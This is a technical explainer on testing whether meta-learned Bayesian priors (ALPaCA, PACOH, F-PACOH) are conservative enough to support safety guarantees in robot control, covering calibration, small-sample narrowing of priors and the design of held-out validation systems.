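# Checking whether a learned prior is conservative: held-out systems, predictive scores and temperature scaling

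## What a learned prior is and when it counts as conservative

Meta-learning trains a model on data from many related systems so that it can fit a new one from very little data. Each system, which the meta-learning literature calls a task, is one member of a family, such as a robot carrying a particular payload. In the Bayesian version, training also produces a learned prior, a probability distribution over the model's parameters that serves as the starting belief about the next system. A controller may use this prior to keep a robot away from obstacles. If the prior is too narrow, the controller will plan as though motions that the next payload does cause could not happen. Someone therefore has to check the prior's width before deployment, which is difficult because we can observe only how a system behaves, not its true parameters.

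### ALPaCA, a model with a learned prior

ALPaCA is a small and unusually transparent meta-learning model. Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018) built it for robotics in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, because engineers in that field often want error bars with their predictions and need them quickly. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) used it in a controller with safety guarantees in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*. The notation below follows the 2020 paper.

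The robot's state x changes under a control input u according to

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ, ξ) + εₜ.

The function h is the physics the engineers already know, g is the part they don't know, and ε is noise. The symbol ξ stands for hidden physical quantities, such as the payload's mass, that stay the same for a whole episode but differ between systems. For each dimension of the state, ALPaCA approximates g by a weighted sum θᵀφ(x, u). A neural network computes the features φ from the state x and the control u. The parameters θ are the weights in this sum, and they form the network's last layer.

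Before any data arrive, the belief about the weights is a normal distribution,

θ ~ N(θ̄₀, σ²Λ₀⁻¹),

where σ² is the noise variance, which the model takes as known, and Λ₀ is a precision matrix, the inverse of a covariance up to the factor σ². High precision means a narrow prior. Each state dimension has its own weights, mean and precision.

Once the robot moves, the features stay frozen and only the belief about the weights changes, by ordinary Bayesian linear regression. After t steps,

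Λₜ = Λ₀ + ΦᵀΦ

θ̄ₜ = Λₜ⁻¹(Λ₀θ̄₀ + ΦᵀG).

The matrix Φ has one row of features for each visited state, and the vector G holds what the known physics failed to predict at each step. The prediction for the next state is again normal, with mean h + θ̄ₜᵀφ and variance

σ²(1 + φᵀΛₜ⁻¹φ).

The 1 in the bracket is the noise, and the other term is the remaining uncertainty about the weights, evaluated at the current state's features. G appears in the mean but not in the precision. The model's uncertainty therefore shrinks at a rate that depends only on where the robot has been, and a run of badly wrong predictions does not widen its error bars.

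The features, θ̄₀ and Λ₀ all come out of meta-training, the offline fitting on data from many systems. Lew and colleagues maximise the summed log predictive likelihood

Σⱼ Σₜ log p(xₜ₊₁ | everything observed on system j up to time t).

Up to constants, each term is −½[log(1 + φᵀΛₜ⁻¹φ) + (squared prediction error)/(predictive variance)]. The logarithm penalises wide predictions and the second part penalises errors that are large for the predicted width, so the optimum is a compromise between them. The sum starts at t = 0, so it includes predictions made from the prior alone. In the training algorithm Harrison and colleagues print, however, every scored prediction follows at least one observation, which tests the prior's initial width less directly. Neither version of the objective contains a true weight vector.

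Researchers still develop models of this kind. *MetaKoopman* (Selim, Bhat and Johansson, 2026) meta-learns a prior over a linear operator that drives a latent state, updates it in closed form as ALPaCA does, and applies the model to a 37.5-ton truck on snow and ice. Its prior also covers the noise covariance, which ALPaCA assumes is known.

### A free-flying robot with an unknown payload

The running example is a simulation by Lew and colleagues of a robot that glides in a plane while carrying cargo, as one might aboard the International Space Station. Its state has six dimensions: two for position, one for heading, two for velocity and one for angular velocity. Its controls are two small forces and a torque. For each new system, the simulation uniformly draws a mass between 25 and 60 kg, a moment of inertia between 0.30 and 0.70 kg·m², and an offset of the centre of mass of up to 7.5 cm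 along each axis. The nominal physics h uses 35 kg, 0.4 kg·m² and no offset. The network supplies 32 features for each state dimension, which makes 192 weights.

The allowed probability of violating any constraint at any time during the mission is δ = 0.1. In each of the n = 6 dimensions, either the prior or the noise can go wrong, so the analysis divides δ into twelve equal parts, δᵢ = δ/(2n) = 0.1/12 ≈ 0.0083.

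### The two assumptions

Under the capacity assumption, every system has a weight vector θ⋆ that reproduces its unknown dynamics exactly, so that θ⋆ᵀφ(x, u) = g(x, u, ξ) for every permitted state x and control u. The phrase "true parameters" refers to θ⋆, so it has meaning only if the assumption holds.

The exact-capacity assumption nearly holds in the free-flyer example. The equations of motion make the unknown part a weighted sum of four functions (the two forces, the moment and the squared angular velocity), and the payload changes only the coefficients. The network has 32 features, which is ample for approximating four functions. But the assumption doesn't hold exactly, because the features are smooth, bounded tanh functions, and no finite sum of those can equal a straight line, even on a short stretch. The best-fitting θ⋆ therefore has some small error. Lew and colleagues call exact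 capacity standard in the literature and reasonable in practice. In their appendix, they show for a simpler linear model that an error of at most Δ enlarges the confidence set by a term containing Δ√t. They leave the extension to ALPaCA for later work.

The other assumption concerns the prior. With probability at least 1 − δᵢ over the draw of a new system,

(θ⋆ − θ̄₀)ᵀ Λ₀ (θ⋆ − θ̄₀) ≤ σ² χ²_d(1 − δᵢ).

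Here χ²_d(p) is the p-quantile of the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. The inequality describes an ellipsoid around the prior mean, called the prior's credible set, which has probability 1 − δᵢ under the prior. The assumption is that this set contains the true weights of at least a fraction 1 − δᵢ of systems. For the free-flyer, 1 − δᵢ is 99.17 percent, and the quantile for d = 32 is about 54.3.

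The probability describes how often the weights lie inside the ellipsoid across different systems. A robot with a given payload has fixed weights, so if they lie outside the ellipsoid, they will be outside it every time the robot repeats the mission with that payload.

*Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2022) assumes that an initial ball of parameters, estimated from data collected beforehand, contains the true parameters with high probability. Luo, Sun and Kapoor call this assumption typical of safe control, and they need it because without an initial ball the first estimate could be arbitrarily bad.

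### Conservative, calibrated, sharp

Lew and colleagues label their second assumption "calibration" but describe it as requiring the prior to be conservative, which is a different property. Coverage is how often a set contains the true value. A prior is conservative if its credible set has at least the stated coverage at the level that matters for the decision. It is calibrated if coverage equals the stated value at every level. Sharpness, a separate property, is how narrow the predictive intervals are.

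An example with one weight shows the difference. The single feature equals 1 and the noise is negligible, so an interval for the weight is also an interval for the prediction. The systems' true weights are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and the example compares four candidate priors, all centred on zero.

| Prior | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 99.17% interval | Width of 90% interval |
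|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.30 | 20% | 49% | 79% | 0.99 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.58 | 39% | 95% | 100% | 1.90 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.00 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 3.29 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 50% | 90% | 99.17% | 1.80 |

The narrowest prior is the sharpest and the least safe. The uniform prior is calibrated. The normal prior with standard deviation 0.58 has the right mean and standard deviation but still isn't calibrated, because its 50 percent interval contains only 39 percent of the systems. Its 99.17 percent interval contains all of them, so the prior is acceptable for a controller that uses only that interval.

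The assumption on the prior is weaker than calibration because it constrains only one level and allows the prior to be too wide, but not too narrow, at that level. Lew and colleagues also note that it is weaker, though they call a model calibrated if it meets their inequality for all values of δᵢ, which strictly means that the model is conservative at every level.

The usual definition of calibration for predictions comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, the share of outcomes that fall below its p-quantile tends to p as the data grow. Kuleshov and colleagues want forecasts to be sharp as well, which they measure by average variance, because a forecaster that ignores its inputs and always issues the overall distribution of outcomes is perfectly calibrated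 but of little use. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) strengthens this objection using a model that predicts bounding boxes in images. Random uncertainties, unrelated to the model's actual errors, were almost perfectly calibrated after recalibration with Kuleshov and colleagues' method.

### Confidence sets that hold at all times

Given the two assumptions, Lew and colleagues prove that the true weights stay inside a moving ellipsoid for the whole mission. The ellipsoid at time t contains every θ whose distance from θ̄ₜ, measured as the square root of (θ − θ̄ₜ)ᵀΛₜ(θ − θ̄ₜ), is at most

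βₜ = σ [ √( 2 log( (1/δᵢ) · √(det Λₜ / det Λ₀) ) ) + √( (λₘₐₓ(Λ₀) / λₘᵢₙ(Λₜ)) · χ²_d(1 − δᵢ) ) ],

where λₘₐₓ and λₘᵢₙ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. For each dimension, the probability that θ⋆ lies in the ellipsoid at every t ≥ 0 is at least 1 − 2δᵢ. Over the six dimensions of the free-flyer the misses add up to at most 0.1, so the sets hold jointly with probability at least 0.9. The controller then plans only trajectories that are safe for every weight vector in the sets.

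The last square root must cover the chi-square quantile as well as the eigenvalue ratio, because the assumption on the prior bounds a squared distance while βₜ is a distance. At t = 0, with all eigenvalues of Λ₀ equal, the free-flyer's radius is 3.1σ + 7.4σ = 10.5σ. With the quantile outside the root, the radius would be 57.4σ, and a set that large could hide the fact that the prior is much too narrow.

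The proof takes three steps. The first splits the error of the estimate into two parts. By the capacity assumption the observations satisfy G = Φθ⋆ + ε, and putting this into the update for the mean gives

θ̄ₜ − θ⋆ = Λₜ⁻¹Φᵀε − Λₜ⁻¹Λ₀(θ⋆ − θ̄₀).

One part comes from noise, and the other is whatever remains of the prior's initial error.

The second step bounds the noise part at all times at once. It uses an inequality that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) derived for sequential decision problems in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*; Lew and colleagues take it from another paper by the same three authors. For any fixed direction, a certain exponential of the accumulated noise has an expected value of at most 1, however long the process runs. Averaging that exponential over normally distributed directions gives a closed-form expression, which is the source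 of the determinants in βₜ, and Markov's inequality limits the chance that this expression is large. To cover all times, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the bound at the first time the inequality fails. The chance of any failure is then at most δᵢ, because any failure implies a first one. The resulting bound has no term that grows merely because the mission is long.

The third step bounds what remains of the prior's error. Comparing eigenvalues shows that its length is at most √(λₘₐₓ(Λ₀)/λₘᵢₙ(Λₜ)) times the original distance between θ⋆ and θ̄₀, and the assumption on the prior bounds that distance except with probability δᵢ. Adding the two failure probabilities gives 2δᵢ. The eigenvalue bound is looser than necessary early on. Because Λₜ can only grow from Λ₀, a factor of 1 would suffice whenever the ratio exceeds 1, so a prior with very unequal eigenvalues starts the mission with a larger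 radius than it needs.

### What a narrow prior does to the guarantee

The prior enters the proof only in the third step, and if the inequality there fails, no other step makes up for it. Suppose there is one weight, with σ = 1 and a feature that always equals 1. The prior has mean 0 and precision 100 (standard deviation 0.1), and the true weight is 1. In the theorem's units, the true weight starts at distance 10, while the radius is 5.7. After 100 observations that average exactly 1, the estimate has moved to 0.5 and its standard deviation has fallen to 0.07. The distance is now 7.1 and the radius 5.1. The true weight doesn't enter the set until after nearly 390 observations, and a robot planning around obstacles will have committed to a path long before then.

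Small errors in the prior's width reduce coverage more when there are many weights. Suppose the true weights follow a normal distribution with the prior's mean and shape, but with standard deviations 10 percent larger than the prior states. In 32 dimensions, the coverage of the 99.17 percent ellipsoid drops to about 93.5 percent. The miss rate per state dimension rises from 0.8 to 6.5 percent, and the joint guarantee falls from 90 percent to about 56 percent. If the standard deviations are 20 percent larger, coverage is about 78 percent, the summed failure probabilities exceed 1, and the theorem no longer gives any guarantee. If they are twice as large, the ellipsoid contains the true weights for only about one system in 500.

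These numbers describe the guarantee, and the robot may perform better than they suggest. The theorem's initial set, with radius 10.5σ, is larger than the prior's own credible set, at 7.4σ, and in the 20 percent case it would still nearly always contain the true weights. More importantly, four physical quantities (mass, inertia and two offsets) determine all of the free-flyer's true weights, so those weights cannot vary freely in 32 directions. If they varied in only four, and the prior mean were right in all the others, even a prior at half the proper width would cover about 99.1 percent of systems, just short of the requirement. The coverage lost to a given error in width therefore depends on the geometry of the learned features, which Lew and colleagues do not describe.

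Their training procedure also favours a narrow prior. Large values of βₜ make the controller overly cautious, so they keep βₜ down by adding a regulariser, a penalty term in the training objective. The penalty is the squared size of the prior covariance multiplied by the squared size of the covariance after conditioning on the training data, so a smaller prior covariance lowers it. They note that this does not compromise safety as long as the regularised model still meets both assumptions, so both still have to be checked.

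### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Lew and colleagues consider likelihood-based meta-training well suited to producing a model that satisfies both assumptions, and they write that the assumptions "can be empirically verified through predictive performance on a validation dataset". If the prior is poorly calibrated, they suggest temperature scaling, which uses a single number, fitted after training, to widen or narrow a distribution.

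There is reason to doubt the first part. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, report that standard maximum-likelihood training yields poorly calibrated models. The share of outcomes that fall inside these models' 90 percent intervals is typically not 90 percent. This result is about deep learning in general, not ALPaCA, but ALPaCA is trained on the same principle. Harrison and colleagues say they have largely not addressed how much data meta-training needs or how badly it can overfit to the training systems.

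Temperature scaling, the proposed remedy, also has weaker support than it appears to. Lew and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Kuleshov and colleagues for it, but that paper adjusts a forecaster's output distribution. Kuleshov and colleagues take a trained forecaster and a separate calibration set, count how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile, and fit an increasing curve that relabels the probabilities. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the nominal 95 percent quantile, the method relabels it as the 80 percent quantile. Given enough independent data, this calibrates the predictions, but it leaves Λ₀ unchanged and so provides no wider ellipsoid of weights for applying the theorem. Applying a temperature to the prior covariance would widen the ellipsoid, but the cited paper does not do this.

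Lew and colleagues report neither a coverage figure for the learned prior nor a fitted temperature. They say they calibrated the prior of a comparison model with random features to satisfy the assumption, but they give no figure for that either. That model fell well short of the required success rate, which they attribute to insufficient capacity. Their evidence for ALPaCA's prior is that the robot mostly reached its goal safely in simulation. This evidence is indirect, because a mission can succeed with the true weights outside the ellipsoid if the planned path does not depend on the directions in which the prior was wrong.

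## Why learned priors often come out too narrow

Maximum likelihood tends to make a learned prior too narrow, and the problem gets worse as the number of training systems falls. A prior fitted to ten robots only estimates how robots vary, and the fitted ellipsoid does not account for the error in that estimate. Flexible features also make the prior narrower, and a penalty meant to make the controller less cautious can do the same.

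### Ten systems are a small sample

Suppose each system has a single weight θ, which is normally distributed across systems with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Suppose also that we can observe the weights of J training systems exactly, which is a generous assumption.

Maximum likelihood centres the prior on the average weight θ̄ and gives it the variance s² = (1/J) Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ̄)². On average s² equals only τ²(J − 1)/J, because the training weights lie closer to their own average than to μ. A new system's weight, meanwhile, differs from θ̄ with variance τ²(1 + 1/J), which is more than τ². Putting these together, the interval θ̄ ± zs contains the new weight with probability

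P( |t| ≤ z √((J − 1)/(J + 1)) ),

where t follows Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The multiplier z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval and 2.64 for the 99.17 percent interval that the free-flyer needs.

| Training systems | Coverage of nominal 95% interval | Coverage of nominal 99.17% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.5% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| 30 | 93.2% | 98.4% |
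| 100 | 94.5% | 99.0% |

At the 99.17 percent level, a prior learned from five systems misses about one new system in ten, nearly twelve times the permitted rate. These figures are averages over possible training sets. If the five weights happen to lie close together, the prior has much lower coverage, and this cannot be detected from the weights alone.

The standard correction divides by J − 1 instead of J, allows for the error in θ̄ and takes the multiplier from the t distribution, which together give exactly the right coverage. With five systems, it makes the 95 percent interval 1.73 times as wide. A Bayesian gets the same interval from a hyper-prior (a belief about what the prior itself should look like) that is flat in μ and log τ, by averaging the prediction over both.

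The fitted prior is more likely to be too narrow when there are more weights. With four weights and 20 training systems, the fitted 99.17 percent ellipsoid covers about 92.5 percent of new systems. With 100 training systems, it covers about 98.5 percent. A covariance matrix fitted to J weight vectors has rank at most J − 1, so with the free-flyer's 32 features per dimension, it has zero width in at least one direction if there are fewer than 33 training systems. This is harmful only if the true weights vary in such a direction.

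Noisy data can make the estimated width zero. Maximum likelihood estimates τ² by subtracting the measurement error variance from the observed variance of the weights. If the result is negative, the best-fitting τ is zero, which implies that all systems are identical. When the measurement error varies as much as the weights themselves, this happens about 36 percent of the time with five systems and about 17 percent with ten.

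### Features can fit the training systems too closely

A network that also learns the features can overfit in another way. Any five functions can be written as their average plus combinations of at most four other functions. With five training systems, a sufficiently flexible network could therefore learn four features that reproduce all five systems and shrink the remaining features towards zero. This raises the likelihood, because its logarithmic term penalises predicted variance that isn't needed to fit the training data. A sixth system may well differ from the average in a way that those four features can't express, and the prior would have almost no width in that direction.

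Most measurements of this effect come from Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions through a mean and a kernel (the covariance between the function's values at two inputs). These measurements are relevant to ALPaCA because of two results in *ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning* (Wu, 2020). First, ALPaCA gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process whose kernel is linear in the learned features. Second, ALPaCA's step-by-step training objective equals the log marginal likelihood of each system's whole dataset, provided that training gives equal weight to every number of past observations. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and maximising it is the usual way to fit a Gaussian process.

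Wu also points out that ALPaCA's features and its prior precision are partly redundant. Multiplying every feature by 10 changes no predictions if the prior mean is divided by 10 and the prior covariance by 100. We therefore can't judge how wide a prior is from Λ₀ alone. We need the predicted variance σ²φᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ, which overfitted features can make small even when Λ₀ looks reasonable.

### What a hyper-prior changed in PACOH

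Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *PACOH*, used PAC-Bayesian theory to decide how strongly a hyper-prior should restrain meta-training. This theory bounds a learner's expected loss on new data by its training loss plus a penalty for moving away from a belief fixed in advance. Minimising their bound gives a distribution over priors P. In the version they use for Gaussian processes, it is

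Q(P) ∝ hyper-prior(P) · exp( Σⱼ log Z(Sⱼ, P) / (m + 1) ),

where Z(Sⱼ, P) is the marginal likelihood of system j's m observations. Ordinary Bayesian inference would not divide by m + 1. With the divisor, a system with 200 observations carries about as much weight as one average observation, so more data from the same five systems can't overwhelm the hyper-prior. More systems can.

The hyper-prior is a normal distribution centred on zero over the parameters of the networks that define the mean and the kernel. The method approximates Q(P) with ten priors and averages their predictions, which widens the result wherever the ten disagree. This has roughly the same effect as the t distribution in the scalar example. However, the guarantee applies to expected loss, not to coverage.

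Rothfuss and colleagues tested calibration on systems left out of meta-training. Each model first adapted to some data from the new system and then predicted the rest. For each of 20 probability levels, they compared the level with the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile, then averaged the absolute differences. The plain Gaussian process in the table does no meta-learning. The unregularised Gaussian process has a learned mean and kernel but no hyper-prior. The neural process is a network that turns a dataset directly into predictions.

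| Dataset | Training systems | Plain Gaussian process | Unregularised meta-learned | PACOH-GP | Neural process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwissFEL, tuning runs of an X-ray laser | 5 | 0.135 | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.131 |
| Cauchy, synthetic functions | 20 | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Berkeley, temperature sensors | 36 | 0.119 | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.210 |
| Physionet-GCS, patients' coma scores | 100 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.299 |
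| Physionet-HCT, patients' hematocrit | 100 | 0.277 | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The hyper-prior lowered the average error on all five datasets, but on the Cauchy functions the reduction was smaller than the variation between training runs. Without the hyper-prior, meta-learning gave worse calibration than no meta-learning on the Berkeley sensors and both Physionet datasets. On Physionet-HCT, the plain Gaussian process did better than every meta-learned model, including PACOH-GP.

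The number of systems doesn't fully explain the size of the gains, since SwissFEL has the fewest systems and shows the largest gain. Rothfuss and colleagues attribute the large gains on SwissFEL and Berkeley to how similar the systems in those datasets are. Even on SwissFEL, the unregularised model's point predictions were worse than the plain process's. Its root mean squared error was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the plain process and 0.38 for PACOH-GP. In a separate test on synthetic functions, the unregularised model predicted its training systems much better than new ones. This gap was widest below 100 training systems and vanished as their number grew.

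These calibration errors have two weaknesses as evidence about narrow priors. They are absolute values, so a model that is far too cautious can score the same as one that is far too confident. They are also inflated with few test points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected error of about 0.33 on one test point and 0.14 on five. If the Physionet figures are averages over patients with only a few measurements each, much of the 0.26 to 0.32 could be sampling noise, and the differences between models would be more informative than the errors themselves.

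### Width where there are no data

Later in 2021, Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues reported in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that PACOH's hyper-prior could still leave a model badly overconfident. A normal distribution over network parameters favours small parameters, but it is hard to tell what small parameters imply for predictions at an input that no training system visited. We want the model to be uncertain there, but nothing in the objective requires it.

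They showed this on one-dimensional functions, with ten training systems and ten observations of each. Conditioning a plain Gaussian process on a data point shrinks its uncertainty near that point, but PACOH's uncertainty shrank across the whole domain, and most of the true function lay outside its 95 percent interval. The earlier table doesn't show the direction of the error, but plots of coverage against nominal level, after one and after eight observations, show that PACOH was overconfident and the plain process was underconfident. PACOH used a single best prior in this comparison instead of averaging ten, which may explain part of its overconfidence.

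ALPaCA can fail in the same way. It has a finite number of weights, and once data from the visited states determine them all precisely, its uncertainty becomes small everywhere, including in states the robot has never visited. The error bars in those unvisited states are too small unless the capacity assumption holds exactly and the features are right far from the training data.

The remedy, called F-PACOH, puts the hyper-prior on the functions themselves. For J systems with Tⱼ observations each, training minimises

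(1/J) Σⱼ { −(1/Tⱼ) log Z(Dⱼ, P) + (1/√J + 1/(J Tⱼ)) · E_X KL[ P(f_X) ‖ ρ(f_X) ] }.

The first term rewards fit to system j's data Dⱼ. In the second, X is a random set of inputs, some taken from the training data and others drawn uniformly from the whole domain, and f_X is the vector of the function's values at those inputs. The hyper-prior ρ is a plain Gaussian process with zero mean. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and has a closed form when both are normal. The learned prior therefore has to stay close to a conservative Gaussian process wherever the data contain no evidence for a different prior. The weight on the divergence falls roughly as 1/√J, so the hyper-prior matters most when there are few systems.

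The divergence in F-PACOH discourages narrow priors but penalizes wide ones much more, which a safety engineer might not want. At a single input where ρ has standard deviation 1, a learned prior with standard deviation 0.1 incurs a penalty of 1.8, while one with standard deviation 10 incurs 47. F-PACOH's protection against overconfidence also depends on ρ being wide enough, and someone has to choose ρ, perhaps by checking calibration on held-out systems.

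In the one-dimensional test, F-PACOH's coverage stayed close to nominal at every level. Rothfuss and colleagues also used the models for Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm searches for a function's maximum by choosing where to evaluate it next. On three simulated families of functions and three hyperparameter-tuning problems, PACOH found fairly good solutions within a few steps and then got stuck, whereas F-PACOH kept improving. ABLR, which is closely related to ALPaCA because it is a Bayesian linear regression on learned features, also stalled early. If a model wrongly rules out a region as the location of the maximum, the optimiser never evaluates the function there and so never collects the data that would correct the model.

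Uniform sampling covers a high-dimensional space poorly, and Rothfuss and colleagues do not expect the method to work well above about 50 input dimensions, as with images. The free-flyer has only nine (six states and three controls). Adapting the method to ALPaCA would require keeping X small, because the values of a 32-feature model at more than 32 input points have a singular covariance, which makes the divergence infinite. The published experiments used 20 points.

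### A penalty that rewards narrowness

Lew and colleagues add a penalty on prior covariance during meta-training, which favours narrower priors. They derive this penalty, which they call β-regularisation, from the ratio λₘₐₓ(Λ₀)/λₘᵢₙ(Λₜ) in the confidence radius βₜ. If no eigenvalue of Λ₀ exceeds 1, this ratio is at most the product of the largest eigenvalues of Λₜ⁻¹ and Λ₀⁻¹, and the penalty is an upper bound on the square of that product.

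A bound can fall while the quantity it bounds rises. For one weight with a feature that always equals 1, raising the prior precision from 0.1 to 1 lowers the product after ten observations from 0.99 to 0.09, but raises the ratio from 0.01 to 0.09. So the penalty doesn't reliably have the effect its derivation suggests. It does shrink the confidence set at the start of the mission by narrowing the prior. In this example, the set's half-width for the weight falls from 18.1σ to 5.7σ. Lew and colleagues report that the bounds are most conservative early in learning, which may be why they found the penalty useful.

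The penalty does not depend on how much real systems vary. Only the likelihood counteracts it, and as the scalar example shows, the likelihood already tends to produce narrow priors when there are few systems. In the free-flyer simulations, the robot reached its goal sooner on average with the penalty, and the success rate stayed at or above the required 90 percent. Lew and colleagues conclude that the regularised model still satisfies both assumptions, though this evidence is again indirect. They choose the penalty's strength on a validation dataset. Choosing it for speed or average accuracy without checking coverage could easily produce a prior that is too narrow.

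### More systems, real or simulated

Training on more systems would be the most direct fix. Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, measured how much this helps when a system's unknown parameters are the entries of a matrix that maps each state to the next. For stable systems with 50 state dimensions, going from 5 to 100 training systems cut the error in the estimated matrix by about 90 percent. With five, the estimates were visibly erratic. Huang and Michailidis leave a theorem on how quickly the learned prior improves with the number of systems to future work. Their experiments measure errors in the matrix and in multi-step predictions, so they don't show whether more systems improve coverage.

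They also report that their training objective beats plain maximum likelihood. The objective adds two terms, the average loss under the posterior Q and the divergence of Q from the prior P. In the same 50-dimensional setting, the squared matrix error was 0.21 with this objective and 1.22 when they fitted the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood. If so, changing the objective would be a cheap cure for overfitting. But whenever Q is the exact posterior, as it is in their model,

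−log Z = E_Q[−log p(data | parameters)] + KL(Q ‖ P).

The right-hand side is Huang and Michailidis's objective, up to a constant factor when all trajectories have the same length. At the default settings, both versions therefore minimise the same function, except that theirs adds three auxiliary penalties. The gap must come from those penalties or from differences in how they ran the optimisation. Removing any one penalty raised the error by at most about 4 percent, so if the penalties explain the gap, they do so jointly. The experiment doesn't show that the objective itself protects against narrow priors.

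Simulation can supply almost unlimited training systems. To build a prior-fitted network, researchers write down a prior over datasets, simulate millions of datasets from it and train a network to predict held-back points in each. The best-known example is TabPFN, which works on tables of data. With so many training datasets, the sampling error in the scalar example nearly disappears, and a sufficiently flexible network comes close to the Bayesian predictions for the chosen prior. How well calibrated it is on real data then depends on whether that prior resembles reality, which simulating more datasets can't show. Similarly, Lew and colleagues can simulate as many payloads for the free-flyer as they like, but they chose the range of masses themselves.

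### The cost of a prior that is too wide

Making a prior much wider can also cause problems. If a controller plans only trajectories that are safe under every plausible weight vector, a very wide prior may leave it no acceptable route to the goal. The method of Lew and colleagues handles a prior that is moderately too wide by exploring. The robot makes short, informative manoeuvres that end back in a region known to be safe, and it sets off for the goal once a safe plan exists. In their low-noise simulations with δ = 0.1, the robot needed 2.3 such manoeuvres on average and succeeded in 93.2 percent of missions.

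They also tested a controller that plans with the mean weights alone, as if the prior had no width. It never explored and succeeded in 19.6 percent of missions. In this example, a prior that is too narrow does far more harm than a few extra manoeuvres.

If the prior is extremely wide, the robot may never deliver its cargo. It can learn only from manoeuvres that it can already show to be safe, and if these are all tiny, they may reveal very little about the payload. The safety guarantee still holds, since a backup controller can keep the robot in the initial region.

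Lew and colleagues note that for Gaussian processes with standard kernels, the confidence radius required by theory is often too large to use, so researchers use a smaller value in their experiments. The proof then no longer applies to the controller they run.

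## Building a validation set of held-out systems

The assumption on the prior is about new systems, so testing it requires systems whose data was not used in meta-training. The main difficulty is getting enough of them, because the strength of the test depends much more on the number of systems than on the amount of data from each.

### The population

Coverage is a fraction of a population of systems, so the tester has to write down which population before collecting anything. For the simulated free-flyer, Lew and colleagues draw the payload's mass, inertia and offset from stated ranges, which define the population. When they tried their method on a real robot that floats on air bearings over a granite table, they used a different population, with masses from 8 to 40 kg, inertias from 0.08 to 0.30 kg·m², and a random sideways force of up to 0.3 N along each axis to represent the table's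 slight tilt. A prior that passes on the simulated payloads may fail on the table, and neither result applies to cargo outside the stated ranges.

The test systems should be random draws from this population. Evenly spaced masses look more thorough, but the calculations below assume independent draws.

### Split by system, not by data point

The common practice of shuffling all the data and setting aside a tenth for validation doesn't work for a learned prior. Every robot in the validation data would also be in the training data, so meta-training would already have fitted the prior to that robot's payload.

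The earlier example of five training systems with one weight each shows how misleading this can be. None of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their average, and the fitted 99.17 percent interval extends 2.64 standard deviations each way. It therefore contains all five training weights, whatever they are, but misses about one new system in ten. With 32 freely varying weights, the corresponding region of a normal prior fitted to 55 systems by maximum likelihood also contains all 55, but only about one new system in six.

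Even after a proper split, thousands of points from one robot with a given payload count as a single observation of the prior, because the robot has only one weight vector. More data make it clearer whether that vector lies inside the credible set, but they still provide only one yes-or-no result.

Different systems may not be independent either. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. On the granite table, a tester could attach 59 payloads and get 59 masses but only one tilt. If the prior is too narrow about tilt, the trials will tend to either all reveal it or all miss it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies controllers that can be observed only from outside, and it keeps the trials independent by resetting the simulator to a new random state before every episode. A tester who can't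 vary a shared condition this way should use the number of tables, not the number of payloads, as the sample size for any claim about tilt.

### Three groups

The tester then divides the systems into three groups. The first is for meta-training. The tester uses the second to fit the temperature, and can also use it to choose the strength of a penalty or decide when to stop training. The third is the test group, which stays untouched until all these choices are final. The tutorial *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes meta-validation on new problems during training from meta-testing on unseen ones afterwards.

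*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) trains a small network, CalibFormer, to correct a language model's confidence when it classifies text from a few examples in its prompt. The network is meant to work on new classification tasks, so the paper divides whole datasets into disjoint groups for training, validation and evaluation. The evaluation group is not used to train the network or to choose which version to keep. Training uses ten datasets and three language models, and evaluation uses eight other datasets and four other models. Three of the new models are tested on all eight datasets, which gives 24 combinations. These are not 24 independent systems, because each dataset appears three times and each model eight times.

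Not everyone separates the groups. Lew and colleagues mention using a validation dataset both to choose the strength of their penalty and to verify their assumptions, but they don't say how large it is or whether the two uses share systems. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) tune a Gaussian process kernel until its confidence intervals are calibrated, and they measure calibration on the same 20 or 40 tasks they later use for meta-learning. They choose only two numbers at that stage, which leaves little room for overfitting. But the prior they then meta-learn is far more flexible, and they support it by reporting that optimisation stayed safe on at least four new tasks.

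### How many test systems

Call a system a miss if its true weights lie outside the prior's credible set. Deciding this takes a good estimate of the weights, which is easiest to get from a simulator. If a fraction p of all systems are misses, then J independent systems contain none with probability (1 − p)ᴶ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/J) ≈ 3/J.

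*Physical AI* gives the same formula for robot trials without a failure, with bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 trials and 5.8 percent after 50.

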